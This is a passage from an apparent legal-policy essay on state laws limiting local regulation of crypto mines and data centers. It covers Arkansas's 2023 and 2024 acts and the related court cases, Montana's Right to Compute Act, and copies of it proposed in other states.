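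The emissions rule resembles Missouri's ban on county health rules for farms, except that the federal government has set emissions limits, whereas Missouri has set none for ammonia. The federal limits date from 1996, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the FCC to explain why they were still adequate. Towns had to accept them in the meantime. Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine, cited the 1996 act in September 2026 as a precedent for federal help with data centers.

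### Drilling in Pennsylvania and Texas

Pennsylvania's legislature passed Act 13 in February 2012, during a boom in drilling for shale gas. The act required municipalities to allow gas wells in every zoning district, including residential ones, as long as the driller could keep the wellhead at least 500 feet from existing buildings. A municipality that kept a stricter ordinance would lose its share of a new fee on wells. Seven municipalities, an environmental group and a doctor sued.

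The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the zoning override by 4 to 2 in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013). Chief Justice Castille, writing for three of the four, relied on a 1971 amendment to the state constitution that gives the people a right to "clean air, pure water" and makes the state a trustee of public natural resources. He reasoned that a trustee cannot order towns to admit an industrial activity everywhere regardless of local conditions, and that the act would burden some communities much more heavily than others. Justice Baer, the fourth, instead found a violation of due process, reasoning that zoning exists to protect neighbors from incompatible uses and that the state had forced towns to write ordinances that failed to do this. The dissenters made the usual argument that a municipality has only the powers its state gives it.

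That argument defeated counties in Iowa and Missouri, and it would probably have won in Pennsylvania without the 1971 amendment or Baer's vote. In 2017 a majority of the court adopted Castille's reading of the amendment. The ruling restored towns' discretion without prescribing how they should use it, and in 2018 a lower court upheld one township's decision to allow wells in all its zoning districts.

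Voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing in November 2014, with about 59% in favor. An industry association and the state land office sued the next morning, but the legislature acted before the courts ruled. House Bill 40, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in May 2015, gives the state exclusive authority over oil and gas operations. A city can still regulate aboveground activity, such as traffic, noise, lights and the distance from houses, but only if the rule is "commercially reasonable" and does not effectively prohibit drilling by a reasonably prudent operator. The law presumes that a rule is commercially reasonable if it has been in effect for five years and drilling has continued under it. Denton's council repealed the ban in June 2015.

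House Bill 40 and the cell-tower rule both forbid local governments to ban an industry indirectly. But a town judges a tower by its own zoning criteria and must support its decision with evidence, while a Texas city must consider whether its noise limit would let a driller work profitably. Neighbors of Texas wells kept the right to sue. The state supreme court ruled on the Gardiners' compressor station, also in Denton County, a year after House Bill 40, and the law did not affect the ruling.

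### What Arkansas gave the miners

Cryptocurrency miners use computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The puzzle secures the currency's shared record of transactions, and whoever solves it first receives newly issued digital money. A mine therefore runs thousands of computers day and night, and fans are the cheapest way to cool them. It needs cheap power and land, but few workers. Hall Booth Smith's *Decrypting “Crypto” in Arkansas’s Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's article sympathetic to the miners, says operators came to Arkansas for inexpensive farmland near electric substations.

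Right-to-mine laws are state statutes that protect cryptocurrency mining from certain local rules, rates or taxes. The main group behind them is the Satoshi Action Fund, a bitcoin advocacy organization whose chief executive is Dennis Porter. It offers legislators a model bill that several states can introduce, and it backed the Arkansas law.

According to Plural Policy's *HB 1799* (2023), a sponsor introduced the Arkansas bill on March 30, 2023, both houses had passed it by April 7, and it became law on April 13 as Act 851. Its official title is the Arkansas Data Centers Act of 2023, although nearly all of the act concerns crypto mining.

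Arkansas *House Bill 1799* (2023) opens with findings that data centers create jobs and pay taxes, and its stated aim is to protect miners from "discriminatory industry specific regulations and taxes". It defines a digital asset mining business as a group of computers at one site that uses a yearly average of more than one megawatt, roughly what 800 homes use. Such a business may operate if it obeys state law on business and taxes, employment law, utility rules and rates, and "any ordinance concerning operations and safety". It may locate in any area zoned for industry, and individuals may mine at home. Miners must pay their taxes in acceptable currency and cause "no stress" on the electric grid, but they do not need to register as money transmitters.

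The act then limits local governments. They could not

- set a decibel limit for home mining other than their general noise limits,
- impose a requirement on a mining business that differed from their requirements for a data center,
- rezone the land under a mine without following state law and local procedure, or
- rezone land with "the intent or effect" of discriminating against a mine.

A mining business could appeal a rezoning, and the state's utility regulator could not set an unreasonably discriminatory electricity rate for it. Publicly owned utilities kept control over their own rules and rates.

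Two gaps made the act hard to apply. It never defined a data center, and a rural county without one had nothing to compare a mine with. It also defined an "ordinance" as one that bans home businesses or requires prior approval for them. Read literally, that definition would have exempted a mine of several megawatts from almost every local rule on operations and safety, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

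A mine could use the act only against a county or a city. Unlike a right-to-farm law, the act did not protect mines from their neighbors' lawsuits.

### DeWitt and Bono

The act took effect on August 1, 2023. Platt reported in *Senator* that many local governments passed noise ordinances aimed at data centers in the months before then, and that state senator Bryan King was already calling for a special session to repeal the act. Two of the counties that passed ordinances that July, Arkansas County and Faulkner County, ended up in court.

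In Arkansas County, Jones Digital was building a mine outside DeWitt and agreed to follow the July ordinance. In October the county passed a stricter one, with limits of 55 decibels by day and 45 at night. According to Hall Booth Smith, it also required the company to notify all hunters who used the area within ten miles. Jones Digital sued. Arkansas Business' *DeWitt Bitcoin Mine Gets Court Victory as Judge Strikes Noise Ordinance* reported that Judge Lee Rudofsky found that the October ordinance violated Act 851 and barred the county from enforcing it. On May 1, 2024, he entered a consent decree in which the county agreed to pay the company $90,000 and pass no rules that discriminated against it, according to Little Rock Public Radio's *Crypto company wins judgment in lawsuit against Arkansas County* (2024).

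DeWitt is a good case for the miners' side. Only one house stood near the site. Little Rock Public Radio's *Residents of two Arkansas towns fight against crypto mines* (2024) gives readings of 70 to 80 decibels for passing cars and about 40 to 50 for the mine, both from the same spot. Two experts testified that the noise would harm nobody. A county that tolerates highway noise but demands 45 decibels from one new company is probably trying to keep that company out. The demand for a list of every hunter within ten miles was also impossible to meet.

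The NewRays One mine at Bono, near Greenbrier in Faulkner County, was much closer to people, across from a church and beside a farming community. Little Rock Public Radio's *Sound complaint lawsuit against Arkansas crypto mine company continues* (2024) described a suit by 23 residents who said the fans whined at 60 to 70 decibels around the clock. Gladys Anderson, who lived a few hundred feet away with her autistic son, said she could not hear cars pulling into her driveway. Shane Markuson, a cattle farmer, said he could no longer hear his cattle from the porch. Residents also reported high blood pressure and houses they could not sell, though these were still only allegations. The station measured up to 70 decibels just off the property, where the county's limit was 60. A 10-decibel increase means ten times the sound energy and sounds roughly twice as loud.

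NewRays tried and failed to get the residents' case dismissed, arguing in part that no court had ever granted what they wanted. It also put up sound walls, which made the site quieter.

### Why the legislature reversed itself

In April and May 2024 the legislature passed two acts that undid most of Act 851. The bill that became Act 174 passed 93 to 5 in the House and 32 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan. The lead sponsors of Act 173 included Senator Joshua Bryant and Representative McClure, who had sponsored Act 851 a year earlier. Bryant was still defending Act 851 in October 2023, when he said in KUAF's *A closer look at cryptocurrency mining in Arkansas* (2023) that mining was no different from other businesses and might turn out to be something that "actually advances us."

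Noise seems to have been the main reason. The emergency clause in *Act 173 of the Fiscal Session* (Arkansas General Assembly, 2024) mentions the influx of mines, their "excessive noise" and the quality of life of people nearby. *Act 174 of the Fiscal Session* (Arkansas General Assembly, 2024) refers to possible damage to residents' hearing, heavy use of power and water, and cybersecurity risks. Legislators had passed Act 851 in eight days with almost no discussion, before most of their constituents had heard a mine. By early 2024 there were several mines, and Judge Rudofsky had shown that Act 851 would stop a county from responding.

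Suspicion of Chinese ownership also mattered. The owners of both companies were Chinese-born Americans who lived in other states, and the state's agriculture secretary had asked the attorney general to investigate miners' ties to China. Both 2024 acts banned ownership by people and companies from certain countries. It is unclear how many legislators would have voted for the noise rules alone.

On April 24, the Senate passed the bill that became Act 174, a week before the judge entered the decree settling the DeWitt case. The injunction of the previous November is therefore a more likely cause of the reversal than the settlement, which Hall Booth Smith says led to it by galvanizing opponents.

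The miners also had fewer supporters than hog companies do. A hog company's growers live in the county and borrow from its banks, while a mine owned by someone in New York or California is tied to the county only by a few employees and the electricity it buys. When legislators rewrote the act's statement of purpose, they kept the sentence praising data centers for their jobs and taxes and dropped the one about protecting miners. They evidently saw the two industries as different, although both use similar machines and fans.

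| Subject | Act 851 (2023) | After the 2024 acts |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules for large mines | No requirement that differs from those for data centers | Limit repealed; a mine must obey any ordinance |
| Rezoning | Must not discriminate in intent or effect | Must only follow ordinary zoning law |
| Home mining | No special decibel limit | No local ban or approval requirement |
| Noise equipment | None required | Liquid cooling, full enclosure, or an approved site in a suitable zone or 2,000 feet from other buildings |
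| Neighbors' right to enforce the act | None | Landowners within 2,000 feet can sue |
| State permit | None | Required from the Oil and Gas Commission |
| Electricity rates | No unreasonable discrimination by the state regulator | Unchanged |

Under Act 173, a company that encloses its machines must reduce the noise to a level acceptable to "a reasonable person under similar circumstances", which is close to the common law test for a nuisance. A neighbor can ask a judge to enforce this without proving any loss in property value. The judge may award legal fees to whichever side wins, whereas Wisconsin's fee rule for farm suits can only help the farm. A court would probably apply the noise duties to companies despite a flaw in the drafting. The duties fall on a "digital asset miner", which the 2023 act had defined as an individual, but Act 173 also gave existing mining businesses 90 days to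 comply.

### What the courts left standing

NewRays sued Faulkner County in 2024, claiming that anti-Chinese sentiment lay behind the county's noise ordinance. In October, after a six-hour hearing, a federal judge refused to block the ordinance. According to Midpage's *Newrays One LLC v. Faulkner County, Arkansas* (2024), he thought all the company's claims were likely to fail. He saw no proof of a discriminatory motive, and he reasoned that the state had authorized the county to pass the ordinance and that limiting noise was an ordinary use of the police power, not a taking. He also found that NewRays could probably meet the limit.

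The immediate threat to NewRays was a county fine of up to $1,000. Arkansas Business' *Crypto Mining Lawsuit Sparks Debate Over Regulation & Ownership* reported that the company's owner, Yunpeng Li, expected the mine to bring in $9.1 million a year, or a little over $1,000 an hour. That fine would not deter the company, although the county could also ask for an injunction. Act 174 allowed the state to charge up to $5,000 a day, about a fifth of the mine's expected daily revenue, and to revoke its permit.

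The state has not been able to use those powers. Jones Eagle, the renamed DeWitt company, belongs to Qimin Chen, a naturalized citizen born in China. In December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Redacted Preliminary Injunction Order* (2024) stopped the state from enforcing its foreign-ownership laws against the company. Chief Judge Kristine Baker thought that federal law on foreign investment and arms exports probably preempted the state's laws.

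The miners' association then challenged all of Act 174, along with Rule K, the commission's new permit rule. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas's *Notice of Preliminary Injunction Order* (April 29, 2025), Baker again found only the ownership limits likely to be invalid, but she declined to separate the permit system from them and blocked the whole act. She did not rule on whether a state may license mines or control their noise. According to *Oil & Gas Commission*, a notice still on the Arkansas Oil and Gas Commission's website in March 2026, the agency was not accepting complaints.

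Neighbors lost the protection of the state permit because legislators had put it in the same act as the ownership ban. When Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders announced an appeal, she spoke of keeping foreign adversaries out of Arkansas and did not mention noise. The Eighth Circuit heard the state's appeal in the Jones Eagle case on January 14, 2026, according to KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership and crypto* (2026). The judges had not yet ruled, but they asked whether the company had sued too early, since the state was still investigating it.

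The association did not challenge Act 173, so the act's noise duties and the neighbors' right to sue remain. Counties also keep their authority, because both 2024 acts deleted the old limits on local rules, as Arkansas Code's *Discrimination against digital asset mining business prohibited* shows. Blocking one of the acts did not bring those limits back. But Act 173 contains the same ownership ban, and a company could try the same argument against it. The legislature has not gone further. A 2025 bill on mines' use of water and power, listed in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), died in committee.

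### Montana, Oklahoma and Louisiana

The Satoshi Action Fund also promoted the mining laws in these three states. In 2019, Missoula County, Montana, required new crypto mines to offset their electricity use with new renewable energy. Montana's Senate Bill 178, sponsored by State Senator Daniel Zolnikov, became law in May 2023, a few weeks after Arkansas's law. It bars discriminatory electricity rates for miners, restricts local governments' power over mining, and prevents extra taxes on cryptocurrency used as payment.

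Oklahoma passed House Bill 3594 in May 2024 and Louisiana passed House Bill 488 the next month, both after Arkansas had changed course. These laws deal less with mining than with the owners of digital money, protecting their right to hold it themselves and spend it. They allow people to mine at home and companies to mine in industrial zones, but both must follow local noise rules. Because this protects miners less than Arkansas's 2023 law did, counties have less reason to oppose it. A resident next to an industrial zone who finds the local noise limit too weak can ask the city council to change it.

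Montana's law remains in force in 2026, and the Oklahoma and Louisiana laws appear to be intact. Arkansas's survives mainly as duties for miners, with some protection for home miners and for electricity rates. The difference is partly luck in where the mines were built. No noise dispute in the other three states after their laws passed drew as much attention as the one at Bono, so their legislators have had less reason to reconsider. The Montana constitution also guarantees a clean and healthful environment, and the state's supreme court enforced that right in a climate case in 2024. A Montana county resisting the mining law could try the argument that worked in *Robinson Township*, which an Arkansas county could not. But in 2025 Montana's legislators passed another of Zolnikov's bills, which extended similar protection to computing in general.

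## Right-to-compute laws, 2025–2026

Zolnikov's 2025 bill, Senate Bill 212, made Montana the first state with a right-to-compute law. The Senate passed it on March 1 and the House on March 28, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Right-to-farm laws mostly restrict neighbors' lawsuits. Montana's act instead requires state and local governments to meet a test close to strict scrutiny before they restrict computing, and it doesn't limit neighbors' lawsuits. Oklahoma voters rejected much the same test for farm rules in State Question 777, but Montana's legislators adopted theirs as an ordinary statute, without a public vote.

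### What the act protects

The main rule of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is that any government restriction on the ability "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful ..." must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". No court has interpreted this rule yet, so for now its meaning depends on the act's definitions.

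The act defines computational resources as any tools or infrastructure, digital or analog, that help people to compute or to store, send or use data. These include laptops, chatbots and data centers.

A restriction can be "any law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" of the state, a county, a city, a town, or any of their departments. This plainly covers a county noise ordinance and a condition on a building permit. An earlier draft, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), also listed "fee". A county that charges a data center for wear on its roads can point out that legislators dropped the word, though the company might reply that a fee is a kind of condition.

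A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The draft had limited the term to public health and safety. The enacted version is broader and gives four examples: ensuring that AI-run critical infrastructure has a risk management policy, addressing fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes, and acting to "prevent or abate common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure".

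The nuisance example is the most useful part of the act for a family like the Millers. The word "prevent" lets a county act before the building opens, when people have the most influence over it. "Common law" means the ordinary test for a nuisance applies, as in the Gardiners' case. A county that writes a rule against this kind of harm doesn't have to persuade a judge that the harm is important enough, but it still has to show that the rule is no broader than necessary.

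The main rule is also badly drafted. It covers government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A company will argue that this clause describes every restriction on computing, so all of them must pass the test. A county will argue that the test applies only to restrictions that actually infringe those rights. On the county's reading the act would add very little, because courts have accepted ordinary zoning since *Euclid*. The company has the better argument, because the legislators' findings apply the test to "any restrictions" on owning or using computing resources.

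The legislature also used those findings to claim a constitutional basis for the act. It declared that two sections of the Montana constitution "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technology. One protects the rights to acquire, possess and protect property, and the other protects free expression. But courts decide what the constitution means, and a judge could treat the findings as a sensible reading of it or as an opinion that legislators held in 2025.

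In *Gacke*, the Iowa court relied on a property clause worded almost the same as Montana's to protect a family from the hog barn next door. Montana's legislators invoked their clause to protect owners of computing facilities. The same section of Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment, and a county could cite that guarantee when defending a rule on water or smoke.

### What neighbors keep

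The act does not bar or limit private nuisance suits. If the fans kept them awake, the Millers could sue for an injunction and for damages, including for lost sleep. The company might argue that an injunction is itself a government restriction, since the act covers every "branch" of state government. That argument is weak because the act's list of restrictions does not mention court orders, and its definition of a compelling interest includes stopping a nuisance. At most, the company could complain that the order went further than necessary.

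| Question | Farm laws | Montana's act |
|---|---|---|
| Can neighbors sue over a nuisance? | Often not after the farm's first year or two | Yes |
| Can they recover for discomfort? | Not in Missouri or North Carolina | Yes |
| Must the business follow accepted practices? | In 37 states | No |
| Does it help to have been there first? | In 23 states | It makes no difference |
| Can a county set stricter rules than the state? | Not in Missouri, whatever its reasons | Yes, if it can justify them |

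The act gives a newly proposed data center beside century-old houses the same protection as one that was there before the houses. The first right-to-farm laws were meant to distinguish between these two cases.

Montana Code Annotated's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets* (2025) bars local governments from keeping crypto mines out of industrial zones or imposing requirements on them that do not also apply to data centers. A county that wants to impose a new requirement on a mine must therefore apply it to all data centers, and may then have to defend it under the Right to Compute Act.

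### What a company could win in court

The 2025 act provides for no fines or damages and does not mention lawsuits. A company that objected to an ordinance would presumably ask a judge to declare it void.

Legislators placed the act in Title 2, chapter 10 of the state code, headed "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property", and provided that the rest of the chapter applies to it. The rest is the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995, which requires state agencies to study the effect of certain actions before taking them, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 2-10-105 — Impact Assessment* (2026). If an agency skips the study, an affected owner can sue to invalidate the action and, if successful, recover attorney fees and court costs, as FindLaw's *§ 2-10-112. Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2024) shows.

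A company that defeats a county ordinance is unlikely to recover its legal fees in the same way, because of the definitions in the older law. Under Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-103. Definitions* (2025), a state agency is a body within the executive branch of state government, which excludes counties. Private property means real property, so servers don't count. The law covers only actions on land, water and other environmental matters that would amount to an unconstitutional taking or damaging of property. A state agency that refused a data center an environmental permit might have to do the study, but it already had that duty before 2025.

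Counties could also argue from the placement, since the chapter heading mentions only state agencies, but the argument would probably fail because the 2025 act expressly names counties. A Montana county that loses would therefore lose its rule and the money it spent defending the rule, but it probably wouldn't owe the company anything.

### The shutdown rule that legislators removed

Zolnikov's bill originally paired the right to compute with a safety rule. Anyone who let AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, would have needed a way to switch the AI off and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to keep a fallback plan, test it, and review it every year.

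Legislators replaced this with a duty to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after the system is running. The operator must consider a recognized standard when writing the policy, but the act sets no deadline and does not require the operator to follow the policy. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the duty. The duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The act does not define that phrase, although its wording closely resembles Colorado's 2024 AI law, which does. The act also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and Ohio's bill repeats the number.

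The State Policy Network's *right to compute explained* says these laws preserve safeguards, often through risk policies and human oversight requirements, and that Montana's law "does exactly this". Montana's law does require a risk policy, but legislators removed the human oversight requirement from the draft.

They also removed the ability to shut down an AI-run facility from the list of compelling interests. If a state agency later required an off switch at an AI-run dam, it would have to justify the rule under the general definition of a compelling interest. It would have a good case, since keeping control of a dam is among the strongest public safety interests, but the operator could make the agency prove that a written policy would not be enough.

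### A noise limit, a moratorium and a cap on water

Suppose the Millers live in Montana, half a mile from a data center. The commissioners are considering a nighttime noise limit of 50 decibels, a two-year halt on new data centers, and a cap of 100,000 gallons of cooling water a day.

The 50-decibel noise limit has the best chance, because it fits the nuisance example, but much depends on where the county measures. If the fans produce 65 decibels at the company's property line, 660 feet away from them, about 53 would reach the Millers, who are 2,640 feet from the fans, because sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the limit applies at the house, the company has to cut the noise by 3 decibels, or half the sound energy. If it applies at the property line, where the field is empty, the company has to cut it by 15 decibels, or about 97% of the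 energy. A judge looking for a less restrictive rule would readily see that the county could measure at the house instead. The county should also be able to explain why it chose 50 and, if it allows a sawmill to be louder, why.

The noise limit may not restrict the use of computing at all if the company can meet it with a sound wall and still run every server all night. In that case, the county would not need to pass the test. It is also unclear whether the county must prove that this building would be a nuisance or only that buildings like it often are.

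The moratorium raises the harder question of whether putting up a building counts as "use" of computing. The county can argue that it is regulating land, since the site has no servers to use and the company is free to own and run them anywhere else. The company can answer that a data center is infrastructure for computing, that the act covers permits, and that nobody can own or use a building the county won't allow. Its best evidence is the nuisance example, because legislators would have had little reason to make an exception for "physical datacenter infrastructure" if the act didn't cover such buildings. The county can reply that the exception would still be needed for buildings already in operation. The company's reading looks somewhat stronger, though neither is clearly right.

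If the act doesn't cover the moratorium, a judge would apply rational basis review and the county would very probably win. If the act does cover it, the county would have to defend a rule that stops quiet data centers as well as loud ones. The company would suggest narrower rules, such as pausing only projects above a certain size or within a mile of houses, or deciding each application separately and setting strict conditions. The county's best reply is that it can't write sensible conditions until it has studied the problem.

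That argument supports a one-year pause better than a two-year one, and so does other Montana law. When Missoula County paused new data centers in July 2026, a county attorney said that interim zoning can last only a year, with one further year possible after another hearing and an explanation, Fairbanks reported in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. The attorney added that the county cannot ban data centers permanently. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that a county must also identify an emergency and adopt rules that directly address it. Even without the Right to Compute Act, the Millers' commissioners could not adopt a two-year pause all at once.

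The water cap is the hardest to defend. Suppose the data center would evaporate 300,000 gallons on a hot day. Heavy water use is not ordinarily a nuisance, so the county would have to rely on the general definition. Protecting the town's drinking water in a drought would surely count as an interest of the highest order. Keeping a river full for anglers might not, although the constitutional right to a healthful environment would help the county's case.

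The company would then argue that a less restrictive protection already exists. WCBI's *As AI investors eye Montana for new data centers* reported that anyone who wants to draw large amounts of water in Montana must go through a state process that is designed to protect existing users and can take years. The company might even argue that this process leaves the county no power over water. The county would do best to tie the cap to the amount of water local wells can replace, and to point out that cooling systems can recirculate their water. A company that could run the same servers on 100,000 gallons would struggle to show that the cap restricts computing much.

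Disputes in Montana have not resolved any of these questions. Residents of Yellowstone County proposed an ordinance requiring two-thirds of registered voters to approve a new data center. The county's lawyers doubted that the ordinance was legal, because the state supreme court had ruled that a citizens' initiative on wind farms exceeded the counties' zoning power. A district court then upheld the county's decision to invalidate the petition after a 2025 law moved the deadline for signatures, according to States Newsroom. Neither objection involved the right to compute. The act is also irrelevant where there is no local rule to challenge, as at the unzoned site near Broadview in the same county.

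### Why a later legislature can ignore the act

An ordinary statute cannot limit what a later legislature may pass, so Montana's 2025 act does not bind future legislatures, even though it covers laws and names the state. If legislators capped the size of data centers in 2027, the newer and more specific law would prevail over the act. They would not need to repeal the act or show a compelling interest, and they could declare the cap narrowly tailored. A company could still challenge the cap under the constitution, but it would have to persuade a court that the constitution protects computing without relying on the statute.

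The legislators who passed the act are already planning rules for data centers. A committee chaired by Zolnikov voted unanimously in September 2026 to advance a draft bill protecting other electricity customers from data centers' costs (Szpaller, *Lawmakers don't want ratepayers saddled with data center costs*, 2026). *Data Centers 101* (2026), a slide deck by Montana legislative staff, lists special electricity rates and reporting of power and water use as ideas for the 2027 session, and includes local permitting and land-use rules among the regulations that apply to data centers. Zolnikov's position is consistent if the act mainly limits counties and agencies, but it is harder to reconcile with a fundamental right.

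Constitutional rights such as free speech matter mostly because an ordinary majority cannot vote them away. The Montana act needed only an ordinary majority and the governor's signature, and a later legislature could repeal it the same way. New Hampshire legislators considered a constitutional amendment that would have bound later legislatures, but it failed. Such an amendment needs the approval of three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters.

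### The model bill and its copies

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and private companies that drafts model bills, adopted its *Right to Compute Act* on August 11, 2025, after Montana had passed its own act. The model bill copies most of Montana's wording, and ALEC advises legislators to place it with their state's law on regulatory takings. The bill omits the duty to write a risk policy but still lists such policies among the compelling interests, so a state that adopted it as written could defend such a requirement if it later imposed one.

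| Provision | Montana SB 212 | ALEC model bill | New Hampshire HB 1124 | Ohio HB 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional basis claimed | Property, expression | Each state fills it in | Property, expression, privacy | None |
| Covers the legislature on paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuisances that justify a rule | Common law | Common law | Common law | Public |
| Risk policy required | Yes | No | No | Yes |
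| Status | Law since April 2025 | Adopted August 2025 | Failed in 2026 | Out of House committee, June 2026 |

New Hampshire's bill was better drafted than Montana's because its wording would have removed the argument about what "infringes" means. Its text, in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), would have barred any government entity from restricting private computing, or otherwise infringing the related rights, without meeting the test. The House passed the bill on March 11, 2026, but after a Senate vote on May 14 it ended in interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026).

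The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* explicitly exempts the legislature. It forbids local governments and state agencies to "maintain" or pass a covered restriction, so it would clearly apply to ordinances already in force. It also gives neighbors less protection. The government could act to remedy public nuisances, but the bill does not mention preventing them. A whine that reaches six houses may be only a private nuisance, and a county that wanted to limit it would have to rely on the general definition of a compelling interest, though private suits would still be possible.

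The Ohio bill had four hearings between October 2025 and February 2026. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists supporting witnesses from the state chamber of commerce, Americans for Prosperity and several think tanks, and one opponent, Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes. The committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, but in August the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page still showed no vote by the full House. The bill will expire at the end of December unless both chambers pass it.

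No state besides Montana appears to have enacted a right to compute by December 2026. An Idaho bill did not get past committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*, which also mentioned a proposal in South Dakota. South Dakota instead passed a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that makes large facilities cover their own costs and lets local governments regulate or block them, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. In late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) was tracking 12 AI bills in nine states, only some of them right-to-compute bills. Two were moving, four had failed, and the other six were apparently idle.

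### Rules about AI

The act counts software, algorithms and machine learning as computational resources, so it also limits how Montana's cities and agencies can regulate AI. For example, a court would normally uphold a city's ban on landlords using pricing software to set rents if the ban was reasonably connected to keeping rents down. Under the act, the city would have to prove that its interest was compelling and that a narrower rule, such as a ban on landlords sharing confidential data with each other, would not achieve it.

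Rules that require developers to test a model before release are also covered, because "test" is on the list of government actions. An agency would have even more trouble with a licensing rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, since it restricts computing directly, whether or not a model has hurt anyone.

The deepfake example is also narrow, covering only people who distribute harmful synthetic content knowing what it is. A city that required safeguards on companion chatbots for children would have to rely on the general definition, because the companies it regulated may have had no such knowledge. A city could probably still forbid its own police to use facial recognition, because the act protects private use.

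ALEC presents the model bill mainly as a response to AI regulation. In testimony for the New Hampshire bill, Morabito (2026), in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, counted more than 2,000 state bills on AI and automation since 2022 and warned that small businesses would struggle with compliance. But most bills never pass. Montana's legislators introduced 48 AI bills in 2025, and the governor had signed two when MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) described the state's new right-to-compute act. Any of the 2,000 bills that did pass would be state statutes, which a right-to-compute statute cannot block.

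Morabito, who works for ALEC, also told the committee that governments would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect". The bill included no such advance review, and Montana's act doesn't either. A rule takes effect as usual, and the government has to justify it only if somebody sues.

In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, calls the right to compute a firewall against government control of computing. His examples include identity checks in Britain, internet controls in China, and a Biden executive order that regulated AI models above a computing threshold. These were acts of national governments, which a Montana statute cannot restrain.

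### Supporters and critics

Supporters make a stronger case when they argue for a general principle. Barkley wants governments to punish harmful conduct and leave general-purpose tools alone, because rules written for today's technology go out of date quickly. He points out that fraud and harassment remain illegal, and that the compelling interests leave room for regulation. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, told a reporter that the laws reverse the burden of proof, so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty" (R Street Institute, *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*). This makes sense for software, because most new programs are harmless and a startup with six employees can't easily persuade a regulator that its program is.

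The principle works less well for buildings. A data center can disturb its neighbors without anyone misusing it, just as a pigsty or Coke's limekiln could, though the limekiln was a lawful and useful business. The nuisance exception allows for this, but it fits noise better than water use, electricity use or diesel exhaust, which residents also object to.

Supporters have also been open about wanting to limit local rules. The Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* argues that the act guards against regulations that target computing under the "mask" of zoning or environmental concerns. It quotes Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, who expected the act to help make Montana "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment." Some local rules do fit that description, such as Arkansas County's demand that a crypto mine notify every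 hunter within ten miles, which would deserve to fail this test. But the test also applies to rules written in good faith by drafters who couldn't afford an acoustic study.

Critics warn that the laws would mostly help large corporations, as Gizmodo reported. The wording protects a student's laptop as well as a company's servers, but no Montana county is trying to restrict laptops, and companies that need permits have the most reason to sue. They also have more money for a lawsuit. If a county spent $150,000 on lawyers and experts to defend a noise limit that helps forty households, it would spend $3,750 per household, even if it won. Under rational basis review, the more lenient standard, the same defense might take a few briefs. The company can treat the lawsuit as a small part of its construction budget.

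So far the act has not deterred Missoula County, whose commissioners unanimously adopted their pause fifteen months after Gianforte signed it. One of them, Josh Slotnick, seemed more worried about the legislature than the courts. He told residents they would have to keep organizing in the state capital when legislators met in 2027, because the legislature had "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

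## Data center moratoria and attempts to override them, 2025–2026

Missoula County's pause was one of many. During 2026, cities and counties across the country stopped accepting plans for data centers or banned them. When Iowa and Missouri counties tried to restrict hog barns, their state legislatures took away that power. Few legislatures have stopped counties from restricting data centers, and in 2026 Florida and South Dakota passed laws protecting counties' power to refuse them. The data center industry's strongest political support now comes from the White House, which has little control over county zoning.

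### How opinion turned

In the summer of 2025, most Americans had no interest in data centers and those with an opinion were evenly split, according to Christian Britschgi's summary of the polls in Reason in September 2026. By the time he wrote, large majorities opposed building one in their own community, and more people said they would rather live next to a steel mill than a data center. Britschgi favors building data centers and calls the reaction a moral panic, so he had no motive to exaggerate it. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* put opposition to a data center in people's own community at 59%. People who oppose one nearby may still want many built elsewhere in the country.

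Elections gave a more lopsided result. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that Ballotpedia, the online elections encyclopedia, had counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026. By the day after the November 3 midterms, voters had decided 47 of them and had chosen tighter control in 46, either by approving restrictions or by rejecting a proposal to encourage building. Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) described anger that crossed party lines. Measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these results overstate national hostility to data centers.

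### Counting the blocked projects

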